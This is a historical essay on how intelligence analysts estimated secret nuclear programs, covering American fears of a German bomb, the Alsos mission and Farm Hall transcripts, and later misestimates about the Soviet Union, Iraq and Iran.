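The fear of radioactive attack shows how this happened. On 15 July 1942, Compton wrote to James Conant, Bush's deputy, that "apparently reliable information" showed the Germans had made the chain reaction work. He didn't name his source, but he was probably repeating the false rumor that Szilard had passed on six weeks earlier.

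Compton went further and guessed that the German reactor had been running for two or three months. He calculated that once it reached 100,000 kilowatts, it could supply one radioactive bomb a day, each able to make a factory uninhabitable for months. He saw a real danger that such attacks would begin within a few months, and the next day he told one of his best physicists to drop his other work and organize a defense.

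According to Goudsmit, some scientists were sure by the end of the year that Hitler would attack Chicago on Christmas Day, and some sent their families to the country. Goudsmit also heard rumors that detectors had been set up around the city. In fact, Germany never built a working reactor.

Compton's decision to prepare a defense was reasonable even if he thought the rumor was probably false, but other people could take his precautions as evidence that it was true. A physicist who saw a colleague send his family away might well have assumed that the colleague had heard something new, when both were relying on the same rumor.

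The assumption also changed how the Americans read new evidence. They had learned a lot about German rockets, partly because people on the ground could watch test flights, but very little about German uranium work. They took the lack of information as a sign of exceptional secrecy. When reports suggested that the German project was small, the Americans suspected disinformation, as they did with the German journals.

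It was sensible for the Americans to consider deception. But they took silence as a sign of secrecy and openness as a sign of deception, so nothing the Germans did could have lowered the estimate. In the odds formula, they were giving every reassuring sign a likelihood ratio of 1 or more.

Robert Oppenheimer told Furman that the Germans might have found a much easier way to separate uranium, perhaps one that would work "in his kitchen sink". This was good advice, since a rival may not copy the analysts' own methods. But it made the problem worse, because failing to find a giant factory was no longer reassuring if the Germans might not need one.

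Groves could have limited this by separating the probability that Germany had a crash program from the probability at which he would stop acting against one. He would then have known what evidence he needed. Instead, he asked only for "positive knowledge to the contrary," which set no clear standard and which almost nothing short of searching the German laboratories could have met in wartime.

### Germany overrated, the Soviet Union underrated

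Houghton argues that American opinions of a country's science strongly influenced estimates of its bomb program. Many leaders of the Manhattan Project had studied in Germany and thought its physicists were at least as good as their own, while many American scientists and officials regarded Soviet science as backward. The Americans therefore credited Germany with a bomb program it didn't have, and then expected the Soviet bomb about four years later than it came.

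Opinions about dictatorship changed in the same direction. During the war, many American scientists thought that a totalitarian government could cut corners and get things done while democracies fumbled. After the war, some leading scientists in the country argued that the Soviet system was too rigid to produce a bomb quickly, citing Germany's failure as evidence. But Germany had never launched a crash program, so its failure was very poor evidence of what a dictatorship could do if it tried. Groves made a similar argument about industry, reasoning that if Germany couldn't build a bomb, the weaker Soviet economy would need decades.

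Houghton's explanation is persuasive, but respect for a country's scientists was not enough to cause alarm. He notes that American scientists also greatly respected their Japanese colleagues, yet the United States made no major effort to watch for a Japanese bomb. It judged that Japan had too few nuclear physicists, too little industry and too little uranium, and it saw no sign that Japan was interested. The mistaken estimate of Soviet uranium ore did at least as much damage as contempt for Soviet science.

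Houghton nevertheless considers the work on Germany a great intelligence success. Groves brought the scattered American efforts under one command, used scientists who knew what to look for, and sent them into Europe behind the armies. By November 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Goudsmit had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves and Bush accepted this at once and convinced the country's leaders. After the war the government broke up Groves's organization, and Houghton blames much of the later failure on that.

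This verdict is fair for the last year of the work but too generous for the whole period. The Americans overestimated Germany from 1942 until the autumn of 1944, while the British reached a better answer sooner by reading journals, lecture lists and radio traffic. The final answer came from documents that Alsos found in a captured city, less than a year before the American bomb was completed. Houghton rejects the idea that Soviet secrecy made intelligence failure inevitable after the war, and he is right that a better organization could have done more with the information it had. But even Groves's organization could not have obtained Soviet physicists' papers the way Alsos obtained German ones, because there was no invading army to follow into the Soviet Union.

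## What Alsos and Farm Hall showed about German intentions

The Allies finally settled the question of a German bomb by searching Germany. The Alsos mission collected papers and uranium and captured scientists, ten of whom the British secretly recorded at Farm Hall. The papers and uranium showed that Germany had never started a crash program. The recordings are the best evidence of why it hadn't, but historians still disagree about how to interpret them.

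### How Alsos worked

General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed the mission in the autumn of 1943. He wanted the investigators to ask about every important kind of military science so that their questions would not reveal a special interest in uranium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). The name the army chose risked revealing that interest, because *alsos* is Greek for "grove". General Groves was horrified when a colleague told him, but he kept the name because changing it would have drawn attention to it.

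Boris Pash, an army intelligence officer, commanded the Alsos mission. From May 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, chose its scientific targets and judged what it found. Goudsmit spoke several European languages and knew many of the German physicists personally. He had never worked on the American bomb, so the Germans could not learn about it by capturing him. The mission had 33 scientists by the end of August 1944, and 114 people in all when the war in Europe ended.

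Alsos used each find to choose its next target. In Rome the physicist Gian Carlo Wick produced a letter in which Werner Heisenberg mentioned that his laboratory had moved to a "woody region" in southern Germany. In Paris Frédéric Joliot named the German scientists who had used his laboratory. He also thought Germany had made little progress, but Goudsmit discounted this because Joliot knew nothing about the work inside Germany. In Brussels an official of the mining company that owned the Congo ore said that before the war German firms had bought less than a ton of refined uranium a month. After Germany invaded Belgium, they took more than 1,000 tons.

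Alsos went to Strasbourg, on the German border, after finding a catalogue from the French university the Germans had taken over there. The catalogue listed three nuclear physicists, including Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. Scientists at the Philips laboratory in Eindhoven also said that Philips had built special equipment for atomic research at Strasbourg. The Allies had again learned where to look from an ordinary academic publication, as they had with Rudolf Peierls's lecture lists.

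### The Strasbourg papers

Pash entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found that Weizsäcker had left. The next day he bluffed the director of the city hospital by demanding to see its atomic laboratory, though he had no firm evidence that the hospital had one. The director took him to a separate wing, where several of the physicists on his list were hiding in medical clothing.

The prisoners told Alsos almost nothing, so their papers mattered more. Goudsmit arrived on 3 December and read them by candlelight while the two armies shelled each other across the Rhine. Most were ordinary letters and notes between colleagues, with some gossip and a few indiscretions. Houghton describes what they showed:

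- Germany had not separated uranium-235 in any useful amount.
- As late as August 1944, its physicists were still at an early stage of their reactor experiments and had not achieved a chain reaction.
- Heisenberg's institute had moved to Hechingen, in southern Germany. One letterhead even gave its address and telephone number.

This evidence led Goudsmit to rule out a German bomb. He put the German work at about the American level of 1940. According to HistoryNet, he was struck most by the "pitiful smallness of the whole enterprise".

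The papers also showed that German leaders had given uranium research a high priority and that the army was taking part. A spy who reported only that would have caused alarm. But a government can assign a high priority without committing many resources, and the letters described work on an academic scale.

Private letters were good evidence because they were written to people who already knew the truth. To deceive the Allies with them, someone would have had to invent years of consistent correspondence and leave it in the right offices. But the letters could only cover work their writers knew about, so they might have contained no trace of a separate army project hidden from Heisenberg's circle.

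Suppose an analyst had put the chance of a German crash program at 20 percent before Strasbourg. If one existed, there might have been a 5 percent chance that the papers of a physicist as well connected as Weizsäcker would show only small-scale research. If none existed, the chance might have been 90 percent. Finding only small-scale research in the papers would then lower the estimate to about 1.4 percent. If the analyst thought a separate crash program had a 30 percent chance of staying out of the papers, the estimate would fall only to about 8 percent.

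### The missing ore and the cave at Haigerloch

Vannevar Bush was satisfied, and told Eisenhower's chief of staff that fear of a German bomb was no reason to hurry the invasion of Germany and lose more lives. Goudsmit wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. In March 1945 Groves wrote, more cautiously, that the papers tended to confirm that the Germans were "now behind us".

Most of the Belgian ore was still missing, which was one reason for caution. In April 1945 an Anglo-American team found about 1,100 tons of it in sheds at a plant near Stassfurt, in central Germany. Many of the barrels had broken open, and the ore had clearly been there for a long time. Groves told Marshall that while the ore was missing, nobody could be sure Germany was not preparing to use atomic weapons. Its capture seemed to him to rule this out.

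The condition of the ore was at least as informative as its capture. Germany had taken about 1,200 tons from Belgium and left more than 90 percent unused. A government running a crash program would be unlikely to leave most of its best uranium in rotting barrels. Before the war ended, however, outsiders could not have seen inside the sheds, and Germany's seizure of the ore in 1940 had looked alarming.

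Alsos also checked for a separate army project. In early April it reached Stadtilm, in central Germany, where Kurt Diebner, a physicist who had managed the army's fission research, had been working on a reactor in the cellar of an old schoolhouse. Goudsmit compared it to the work of "a rather poor university". In Heidelberg the physicist Walther Bothe described the whole national effort as his own group, Heisenberg with ten other physicists, and three smaller groups, one of them a man and his wife. Bothe left out Diebner's group, but even with it included, a crash program would have had to be much larger.

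On 23 April Pash captured the town of Haigerloch, where Heisenberg's team had put its last reactor in a cave under a cliff. The Germans had buried the uranium in a nearby field and hidden the heavy water in an old mill. Allied scientists measured the reactor and judged it too small to sustain a chain reaction. According to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), the reactor had used about 1.4 tons of heavy water. That was less than a quarter of what the first American heavy-water reactor held.

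By this time Alsos was also trying to keep German uranium and physicists from the Soviet Union. On 15 March 1945, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed the Auer company's uranium plant at Oranienburg, which Soviet forces were about to capture. Other bombers attacked the German army's headquarters at Zossen to disguise the purpose of the raid. Most of the Americans had stopped worrying about a German bomb, but an outsider who saw Alsos expanding that winter might have concluded that they still feared one.

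### What Germany decided in 1942

The German army took over fission research when the war began. In December 1941, as the campaign in Russia went wrong, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results soon enough to use in the war. The army reviewed the uranium work in February 1942 and handed it to the Reich Research Council, the state body for scientific research.

Popp and colleagues found that the technical chapters of the army's report, based on 140 secret reports, described no work toward an explosive made from element 94, now called plutonium. Their only account of how a bomb would work was an early idea of Heisenberg's for an exploding reactor. The army praised the prospect of a plutonium explosive at the beginning and end of the report, so anyone who read only those parts would have been misled. The plan was to build a reactor first and then develop it as a power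 source, perhaps for ships. According to the report, it was too early to judge the prospects for an explosive.

That same month Heisenberg told officials that enough uranium-235 would produce an explosion of "utterly unimaginable effect". In June he and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. They told him that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)*. Their estimate was optimistic, since the far larger Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start. Speer did not expect nuclear energy to affect the war, but he encouraged the scientists to continue their research.

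Popp and colleagues, relying on Speer's memoirs, write that he started the V-2 rocket program only after he had become convinced that an atomic bomb was futile. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks and used some 60,000 prisoners and forced laborers, a third of whom died. Germany was therefore capable of something close to a crash program. Outsiders who concluded from its resources that it might have one were partly right, but they were wrong about which weapon it had chosen.

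| | German uranium project | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 10 million marks ($4 million at the 1940 exchange rate) | About $2 billion |
| People | About 100 scientists | About 125,000 workers of all kinds at the peak |
| Uranium metal | 13.7 tons produced during the whole war | About 100 tons in one test reactor at Oak Ridge |
| First self-sustaining reactor | None | December 1942 |

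By these figures the Americans spent about 500 times as much as the Germans. The staff numbers exaggerate the gap somewhat because the German figure leaves out technicians, factory workers and forced labor. The Auer company alone used about 2,000 women from the Sachsenhausen concentration camp.

Germany's leaders had no strong reason to order an industrial effort while it might still have helped them. Until late 1941 they expected to win without a new weapon, and by 1942 they needed weapons that would be ready sooner. Popp and colleagues add that officials never had a proper proposal to consider. The German project never produced anything like the memorandum explaining how a uranium bomb would work, which Peierls and Otto Frisch, another refugee physicist in Britain, wrote in only a few days in March 1940. Their estimate that a bomb would need only about 600 grams of uranium-235 was much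 too low, but it helped persuade the British that a bomb was possible.

### The ten scientists at Farm Hall

The British held ten Germans at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946. They were Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Diebner, Otto Hahn, Paul Harteck, Karl Wirtz, Erich Bagge, Horst Korsching, Max von Laue and Walther Gerlach. Gerlach had led the project at the end of the war. Laue had long opposed the Nazis, and the physicist Jeremy Bernstein suggests in The New York Review of Books (1992) that the Allies included him mainly to protect him.

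British intelligence had hidden microphones in all the bedrooms and living rooms. The officers in charge wrote reports with translated extracts, which their superiors passed on to Washington. When Diebner wondered early on whether there were microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said the British didn't know "the real Gestapo methods".

Before the news of Hiroshima, the German scientists assumed that they were ahead. Goudsmit had questioned several of them without revealing how far the Americans had got, and Heisenberg later complained that Goudsmit had lied very cleverly. On 4 August Gerlach recalled telling a British officer that the Germans had known "absolutely nothing" about enemy work on uranium, and that the reports they had received were absurd.

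Shortly before dinner on 6 August the officer, Major Rittner, told Hahn that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. Hahn felt responsible for the deaths and needed several drinks before he could go down and tell the others. Most of them didn't believe it. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium and suggested that the weapon was a new chemical explosive or that some amateur had fooled the American government. Weizsäcker doubted it had anything to do with uranium. Hahn told Heisenberg that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, the Germans were all "second-raters".

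At nine o'clock the German scientists held at Farm Hall heard the BBC's official announcement of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and accepted that it was true. Gerlach went to his room and sobbed. The others argued late into the night about who was to blame for Germany's failure to build a bomb, and whether they had wanted one at all.

Their disbelief shows that the German physicists had made the opposite mistake to the Americans. They had decided that nobody, including the Americans, could finish a bomb during the war. Both groups assumed that their rival's program resembled their own, so the Americans feared a crash program that didn't exist and the Germans overlooked a real one. The Germans' mistake was probably harder to discover, because a group that doesn't expect a rival to have a crash program has little reason to look for one.

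### Heisenberg's missing calculation

Later that evening Hahn asked Heisenberg how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Heisenberg replied that he had never worked it out because he had never believed anyone could get pure uranium-235. He then made an estimate, which was badly wrong.

Heisenberg began correctly. If every fission causes two more, the number doubles with each generation. After about 80 generations the total is roughly 2⁸¹, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions, which is nearly all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 and enough for a huge explosion. But he then estimated how far the neutrons would travel over those generations and used that distance to estimate the bomb's size, which gave him a sphere weighing about a ton. By mid-August Oak Ridge had produced only about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb.

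He should have asked whether each generation would be larger than the last. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, so the reaction grows if more than 40 percent of them cause another fission before escaping:

**2.5 × (fraction of neutrons that cause another fission) > 1**

A reaction can therefore keep growing even if more than half the neutrons escape, so the sphere can be much smaller. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 58 kilograms, and less if it is surrounded by material that reflects neutrons. On 14 August Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture that used the right method and arrived at 16 kilograms, which Bernstein considers reasonably close.

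Heisenberg corrected his mistake in about a week, so he could almost certainly have done the calculation in 1940 if he had seriously tried. But at dinner Hahn had asked why Heisenberg used to say that a bomb needed 50 kilograms when he was now talking about tons. The German army had also used a figure of about 100 kilograms, and it is unclear who calculated it. Mark Walker, a leading historian of the German project, attributes Heisenberg's performance that evening to temporary confusion.

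One popular explanation for the German failure, which Groves supported, is that the Germans greatly overestimated how much material a bomb would need. Heisenberg did so at Farm Hall, but the German army's figure was less than twice the correct one for a bare sphere. This weakens the explanation, because officials who used the army's figure in 1942 could not have rejected a bomb for needing tons of uranium-235.

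### How far can we trust the transcripts?

The British government kept the transcripts secret until 1992. By then both the recordings and the original German transcripts had apparently disappeared. The surviving text is mostly an English translation of the parts that British officers thought worth reporting. Even the 1993 German edition is largely a translation back from English, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall*, and it leaves out Heisenberg's lecture of 14 August. Historians therefore have to be careful about arguments that depend on a single word.

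Some detainees also spoke less freely than others. Wellerstein notes that Diebner, who had run a separate research group, said very little when the others first heard the news, so we can't assume he was as surprised as Heisenberg.

Wellerstein thinks there are some signs that the scientists suspected the British were listening. But they said a lot that they would probably have kept to themselves if they had thought the British could hear them. On 4 August Heisenberg told the others that he had burned his letters from his informant in Switzerland. He also talked about working for the Soviet Union if it made a better offer. On the night of the news, Gerlach warned Hahn that they must not say in front of the British that they should have tried harder.

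More seriously, the scientists had strong reasons to deceive each other and themselves. They had just learned that they had lost a race most of them thought they were leading, and they would soon have to explain this at home and abroad. The next day Weizsäcker suggested that history would record that Germany had developed a peaceful reactor under Hitler while the Americans and British built a "ghastly weapon of war", although Germany had not built a working reactor.

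The German scientists' remarks in the first few hours after they heard about Hiroshima are better evidence of their knowledge than their later explanations are of their intentions. Heisenberg had no time to prepare his wrong answer about critical mass, and it embarrassed him in front of a colleague. Weizsäcker's account of their motives is weaker evidence because it made everyone in the room look better.

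### Did Heisenberg hold back?

Many people expected the Farm Hall transcripts to be a "smoking gun", according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*. Instead, people have used the recordings to support radically different arguments, as Dahn points out in *The Use and Abuse of Nuclear History* (2021).

Goudsmit blamed arrogance, Nazi ideology and Heisenberg's own mistakes for the German project's failure to build a bomb. Bernstein puts more weight on poor organization, comparing the project to a group of competing university physics departments. In *Heisenberg's War* (1993), Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg deliberately held back and discouraged officials from attempting a bomb. Walker gives more weight to priorities and resources, arguing that the scientists made as much progress as they could with what they had, but that the state never made the necessary industrial effort.

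The transcripts give Powers some support. Heisenberg said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb. Weizsäcker said they had failed because the physicists, "on principle", had not wanted to succeed. Some evidence from outside Farm Hall also supports Powers. According to Popp and colleagues, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker blocked a plan to take a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, from occupied Copenhagen to Germany. Cyclotrons were then the only way to make enough plutonium to study.

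But several of their colleagues disagreed. Hahn immediately said that he didn't believe Weizsäcker, although he was thankful they had failed. Bagge called the claim absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of everyone. Bagge remembered a meeting in September 1939 at which Bothe had stood up and said the work must be done. Heisenberg's lecture in February 1942 also fits badly with a plan to discourage officials, since he told them how powerful the explosive would be.

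If Heisenberg had sabotaged a bomb, that night would have been a natural time to tell his friends, and there is no record that he did. He had a reason to keep quiet, because Gerlach already feared that Germans would treat them as traitors. Still, it is hard to see why Heisenberg would have faked a wrong calculation in private with Hahn, who had just thanked God that they had not made a bomb.

The simplest explanation is that Heisenberg thought a bomb was out of reach during the war and was relieved to think so. He said that in the spring of 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had "the moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Their reluctance could have been a moral scruple or a fear of promising something they couldn't deliver. Nobody ordered them to build a bomb, so we don't know what they would have done if someone had.

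An outsider in 1942 would have had trouble telling these explanations apart, because each led to a small reactor project. The differences would have mattered more for predicting what Germany would do next, since a government can replace one reluctant physicist much faster than it can make up for years of not building factories.

### Could Germany have built a bomb?

Popp and colleagues used the costs and timetable of the Manhattan Project to estimate what Germany could have done, and concluded that a uranium bomb was out of reach. The Oak Ridge plants cost about $1.2 billion and needed a huge workforce, and similar plants in Germany would have been an easy target for Allied bombers. Electricity alone would not have ruled them out, since Oak Ridge was using nearly 1 percent of American electricity by the end of the war, or about 3 percent of Germany's output in 1943.

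Plutonium would have been cheaper. The plutonium plants at Hanford cost about $390 million, roughly half the cost of the V-2 at the 1940 exchange rate. A 100-megawatt reactor makes about 75 grams of plutonium a day, so it would have needed about 80 days to make the 6 kilograms for one bomb, plus time to cool and process the fuel. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started a well-organized program by mid-1940, though they consider success very unlikely. That estimate also assumes no major delays, and Germany would probably have had to build the plants underground.

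Popp and colleagues cite newer research which found that Bothe was correct when he measured that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor. German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite, so heavy water was a sensible choice for Germany. Many accounts, including Bernstein's, describe Bothe's result as a mistake.

These results make the early American fear look more reasonable. In 1940 nobody outside Germany could have ruled out a German plutonium program, and such a program might have had a small chance of success. By the summer of 1942, when American scientists were most alarmed, it was probably too late for Germany to build a bomb before its defeat.

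### Did Alsos miss a larger program?

A few writers argue that Germany got much further. In *Hitlers Bombe* (2005), the historian Rainer Karlsch wrote that German scientists had worked on small bombs that used nuclear fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Popp and colleagues say that such bombs were physically impossible. In *Forgotten Creators of the German Atomic Bomb*, Rider goes further than Karlsch and argues that Germany carried out test explosions on the Baltic coast, in Poland and in central Germany between October 1944 and March 1945.

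Some of Rider's criticisms of the usual evidence are fair. He points out that many German nuclear scientists were never at Farm Hall, that the transcripts cover only a small part of six months of conversation, and that scientists had good reasons after the war to play down their work for Hitler. He also cites sources that put the uranium Germany took from Belgium at 3,500 tons, not the usual 1,200. If the higher figure is right, the ore at Stassfurt was less than a third of the total, and most of the uranium is unaccounted for.

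But these gaps are not evidence of a bomb. Rider argues that Alsos failed to investigate important sites and that the Allies would have classified anything more advanced that they found. Both are possible and could explain why evidence is missing, but neither shows that it ever existed. The Americans had made the same mistake during the war, when they took the lack of news from Germany as a sign of exceptional secrecy.

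Germany would have needed a large enrichment plant or a powerful reactor to make the material for a fission bomb. Alsos found neither, and the only reactors it found were unfinished experiments. Anyone who claims that Germany tested a fission bomb has to explain where the material came from.

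## How later secret nuclear programs were found or missed

In the 1940s American analysts feared a German crash program that did not exist, then predicted that the Soviet bomb would come about four years later than it did. Researchers have checked how well intelligence agencies judged later nuclear programs. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because the studies counted different things.

### Counting the errors

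The best-known study is *Misestimation* (2014), by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount. It compares American estimates with later evidence on 16 countries that had supposedly sought nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that, by Montgomery's count in 2010, the United States had overestimated the programs of nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. An early version of the study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), attributes the errors mainly to government policy, and less to culture, organizations and institutions.

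Montgomery's example of policy distorting estimates was North Korea. In the 1990s, when Washington was still talking to it, American analysts thought it could make a few plutonium bombs. Relations then worsened, and in 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium as well. Montgomery considered that claim dubious. But in November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. An estimate can change with policy and still be close to the truth, though the hall doesn't prove the accusation was accurate in 2002.

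Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates in American, British and German archives and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In Good Authority, he puts American and British accuracy at well over 90 percent and finds that, since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

A score above 90 percent is weak evidence of skill at detecting secret programs, because most countries have no weapons program. If 2 countries out of 40 have secret programs, an agency that answers "no program" every time will be right 95 percent of the time and miss both. Montgomery and Mount's sample has the opposite problem, because it contains only countries suspected of having a program and so leaves out nearly all the easy correct answers.

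Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) is the closest study to a test of whether analysts can detect a decision, because it examines American judgments of other countries' intentions. He checked almost 200 judgments made from 1957 to 1966 and found nearly 80 percent of them correct. His *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows that accuracy rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960. When analysts treated an outcome as certain, they were right 6 times out of 14 in 1957 and 1958, and 29 times out of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

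Most of the early errors were false alarms about friendly countries such as Canada, Sweden and Japan. Miller thinks accuracy improved because the analysts learned from these errors, and he finds little support for crediting the new spy satellites. But a good record on Canada is little evidence that analysts could detect hidden programs. Their accuracy fell for Israel, which was secretly building a reactor to make plutonium.

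Miller's false alarms date mostly from the late 1950s and Bollfrass's underestimates from the 1960s onward, so both may be right.

Some overestimates probably came from expecting later programs to move as fast as the early ones. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 projects that began with a clear political commitment to build a bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded by 2013, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames leaders who interfered with their scientists. A Carnegie Endowment chapter (2019) suggests that so few suspected states got the bomb also because the estimates that labeled them as aspirants were often skewed. On this view, some of the "failed" programs never had a government's full commitment.

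None of these studies measures how long a program ran before outsiders noticed it. The case histories allow a rough comparison.

| Program | Start | Strong outside evidence | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | August 1945 | December 1946 to mid-1947 | Calcium orders |
| Israeli reactor at Dimona | About 1958 | Late 1960 | Photographs and a visiting scientist's report |
| Iraqi enrichment | After June 1981 | Mid-1991 | A defector and inspectors |
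| Iraqi crash program | August 1990 | August 1995 | A defector |
| Syrian reactor | About 2000 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside the building |

The delays run from 16 months to about ten years, though the table cannot include a program that nobody ever found. Some agencies took much longer than others. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, West German intelligence still had no proof in 1985 that Israel had operational nuclear weapons. A test is easier to predict than a decision because it comes after years of visible work. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Americans announced China's first test, in 1964, a few weeks before it happened.

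### What the world missed in Iraq before 1991

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. Hymans thinks the reactor was no real threat and that the attack itself prompted Saddam Hussein to order a secret bomb project. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues instead that Israel's willingness to use force stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran from getting the bomb. Both could be partly right, since the attack closed off one route to plutonium but gave Iraq a reason to enrich uranium in secret.

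Iraq spent about $1 billion on the project over nearly a decade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, visited Iraq regularly during those years but checked only the material Iraq had declared. According to the IAEA, the press speculated for years about secret work, but there was no hard information.

Analysts also focused on the wrong machines in Iraq. Foreign intelligence had told the IAEA inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War to look for centrifuges. Iraq did have a centrifuge program, but it had put more of its effort into calutrons, which Oak Ridge had used during the Second World War. A calutron sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply. It uses so much electricity for so little product that the Americans had stopped enriching bomb uranium this way soon after 1945,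 and few analysts expected anyone to revive the method. The CIA had made a similar mistake in the 1940s when it assumed that the Soviets would not mine low-grade uranium ore.

David Kay, who led some of the inspections, later explained that the Iraqis had buried the power lines to their main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, and had put no security fence around it. An analyst studying satellite photographs would have looked for overhead power lines and a fence.

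Evidence of Iraq's calutrons came from a defector, hostages' clothes and inspectors' photographs. In the spring of 1991 a defecting Iraqi engineer described the calutrons to the Americans. American laboratories reportedly found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at its main nuclear center. In late June, inspectors photographed trucks hauling calutron parts away from a site near Falluja while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. On 7 July Iraq admitted to more of its nuclear work but, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), still denied the purpose of its weapons design center and the location of its centrifuge work.

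Iraq also had a separate crash program that nobody found in 1991. Iraq launched it after invading Kuwait in August 1990, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. The plan was to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had already supplied, then build one or two bombs. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that Iraq could have finished in 1991 at the earliest.

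An outsider had almost no chance of detecting this decision from physical evidence. The plan required no new mine, reactor or enrichment plant. The fuel was under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors counted it regularly, but they could have found all of it in place at every count until the day Iraq started cutting it up. A complete count therefore did not rule out a plan to take the fuel.

The crash program stayed secret until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the supervisor of his weapons programs, defected to Jordan. By then inspectors had been searching Iraq for more than four years, with far more access than any spy could get. Missing the program did little harm, because it had hit technical problems and made almost no progress. The IAEA later verified all the fuel and removed it from Iraq, according to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry.

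The discoveries of 1991 nevertheless made Western analysts much more pessimistic. The British concluded that, without the war, Iraq could have had a bomb by 1993, two years earlier than their prewar estimate. The Iraq Inquiry found that they afterwards tended to judge Iraq's potential on a "worst case" basis. Hymans thinks the analysts misread the program. Despite heavy spending, Iraq had produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched.

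### The aluminum tubes of 2002

Inspections ended Iraq's nuclear program. In January 2003 the IAEA reported, in a text published by the Acronym Institute, that it had destroyed, removed or disabled everything Iraq could have used to make significant amounts of bomb material. But the inspectors had left in December 1998, and outsiders could see very little after that.

At first, American intelligence agencies showed little alarm about Iraq. Their 2001 statement on worldwide threats did not mention the possibility of Iraqi nuclear weapons, according to the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar, whom Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* quotes. In October 2002, however, most of those agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it.

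The main physical evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuge rotors, the cylinders that spin the uranium gas. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy disagreed because the tubes had the same alloy and dimensions as those in an 81-millimeter artillery rocket that Iraq had been making for years. The walls were also thicker than a good rotor needs, and Iraq's earlier centrifuges had used wider rotors made of other materials. The State Department's intelligence bureau shared these doubts and saw no convincing case that Iraq had restarted a full program.

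The disagreement was about how likely Iraq was to order such tubes if it had no nuclear program. An analyst might start with a 30 percent chance of a revived program and think such a program would order these tubes half the time. If he believes hardly anyone would use such expensive metal for rockets, he might put the chance of the order without a program at 5 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and his estimate of the chance of a revived program rises to 81 percent. If he knows about the rockets and puts the chance of the order without a program at 45 percent, his estimate rises only to 32 percent.

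The analysts who traced the Bitterfeld calcium in 1947 surveyed its other uses before drawing a conclusion. In 2002, government experts had already identified the other use for the tubes, but most agencies set their explanation aside.

Analysts had other evidence, such as Iraqi purchases of magnets and machine tools, but these goods too had ordinary uses. The purchases looked suspicious mainly to people who already believed in the program, so they could not independently confirm it.

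Iraq had hidden a huge program before 1991 and lied to inspectors afterwards, so many analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. American analysts had interpreted German silence the same way during the Second World War. Saddam made matters worse by bluffing. According to PBS (2004), Charles Duelfer, who led the later American search for weapons, told Congress that Saddam had wanted the world to think he had more than he did, and that the United States had few sources inside Iraq.

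Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director told the UN Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. This finding deserved much more weight than a lack of evidence from a country closed to inspectors, because the inspectors had visited the suspected sites. The United States invaded two weeks later. According to RFE/RL, Duelfer's report concluded in 2004 that Iraq had not been trying to restart its nuclear program.

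The estimate may have influenced the decision for war less than people often assume. Pillar writes that the Bush administration had not asked for it, and that only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at the full text before Congress voted. That fits Montgomery's view that policy tends to come first. It doesn't excuse the analysts, who could have reported the tubes as weak evidence whatever the president wanted.

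### How analysts inferred a halt in Iran

In 2005, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In December 2007, they published a new judgment, also with high confidence, that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in the fall of 2003. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) points out that the agencies had changed their view of Iran's intentions but had hardly changed their view of its capability.

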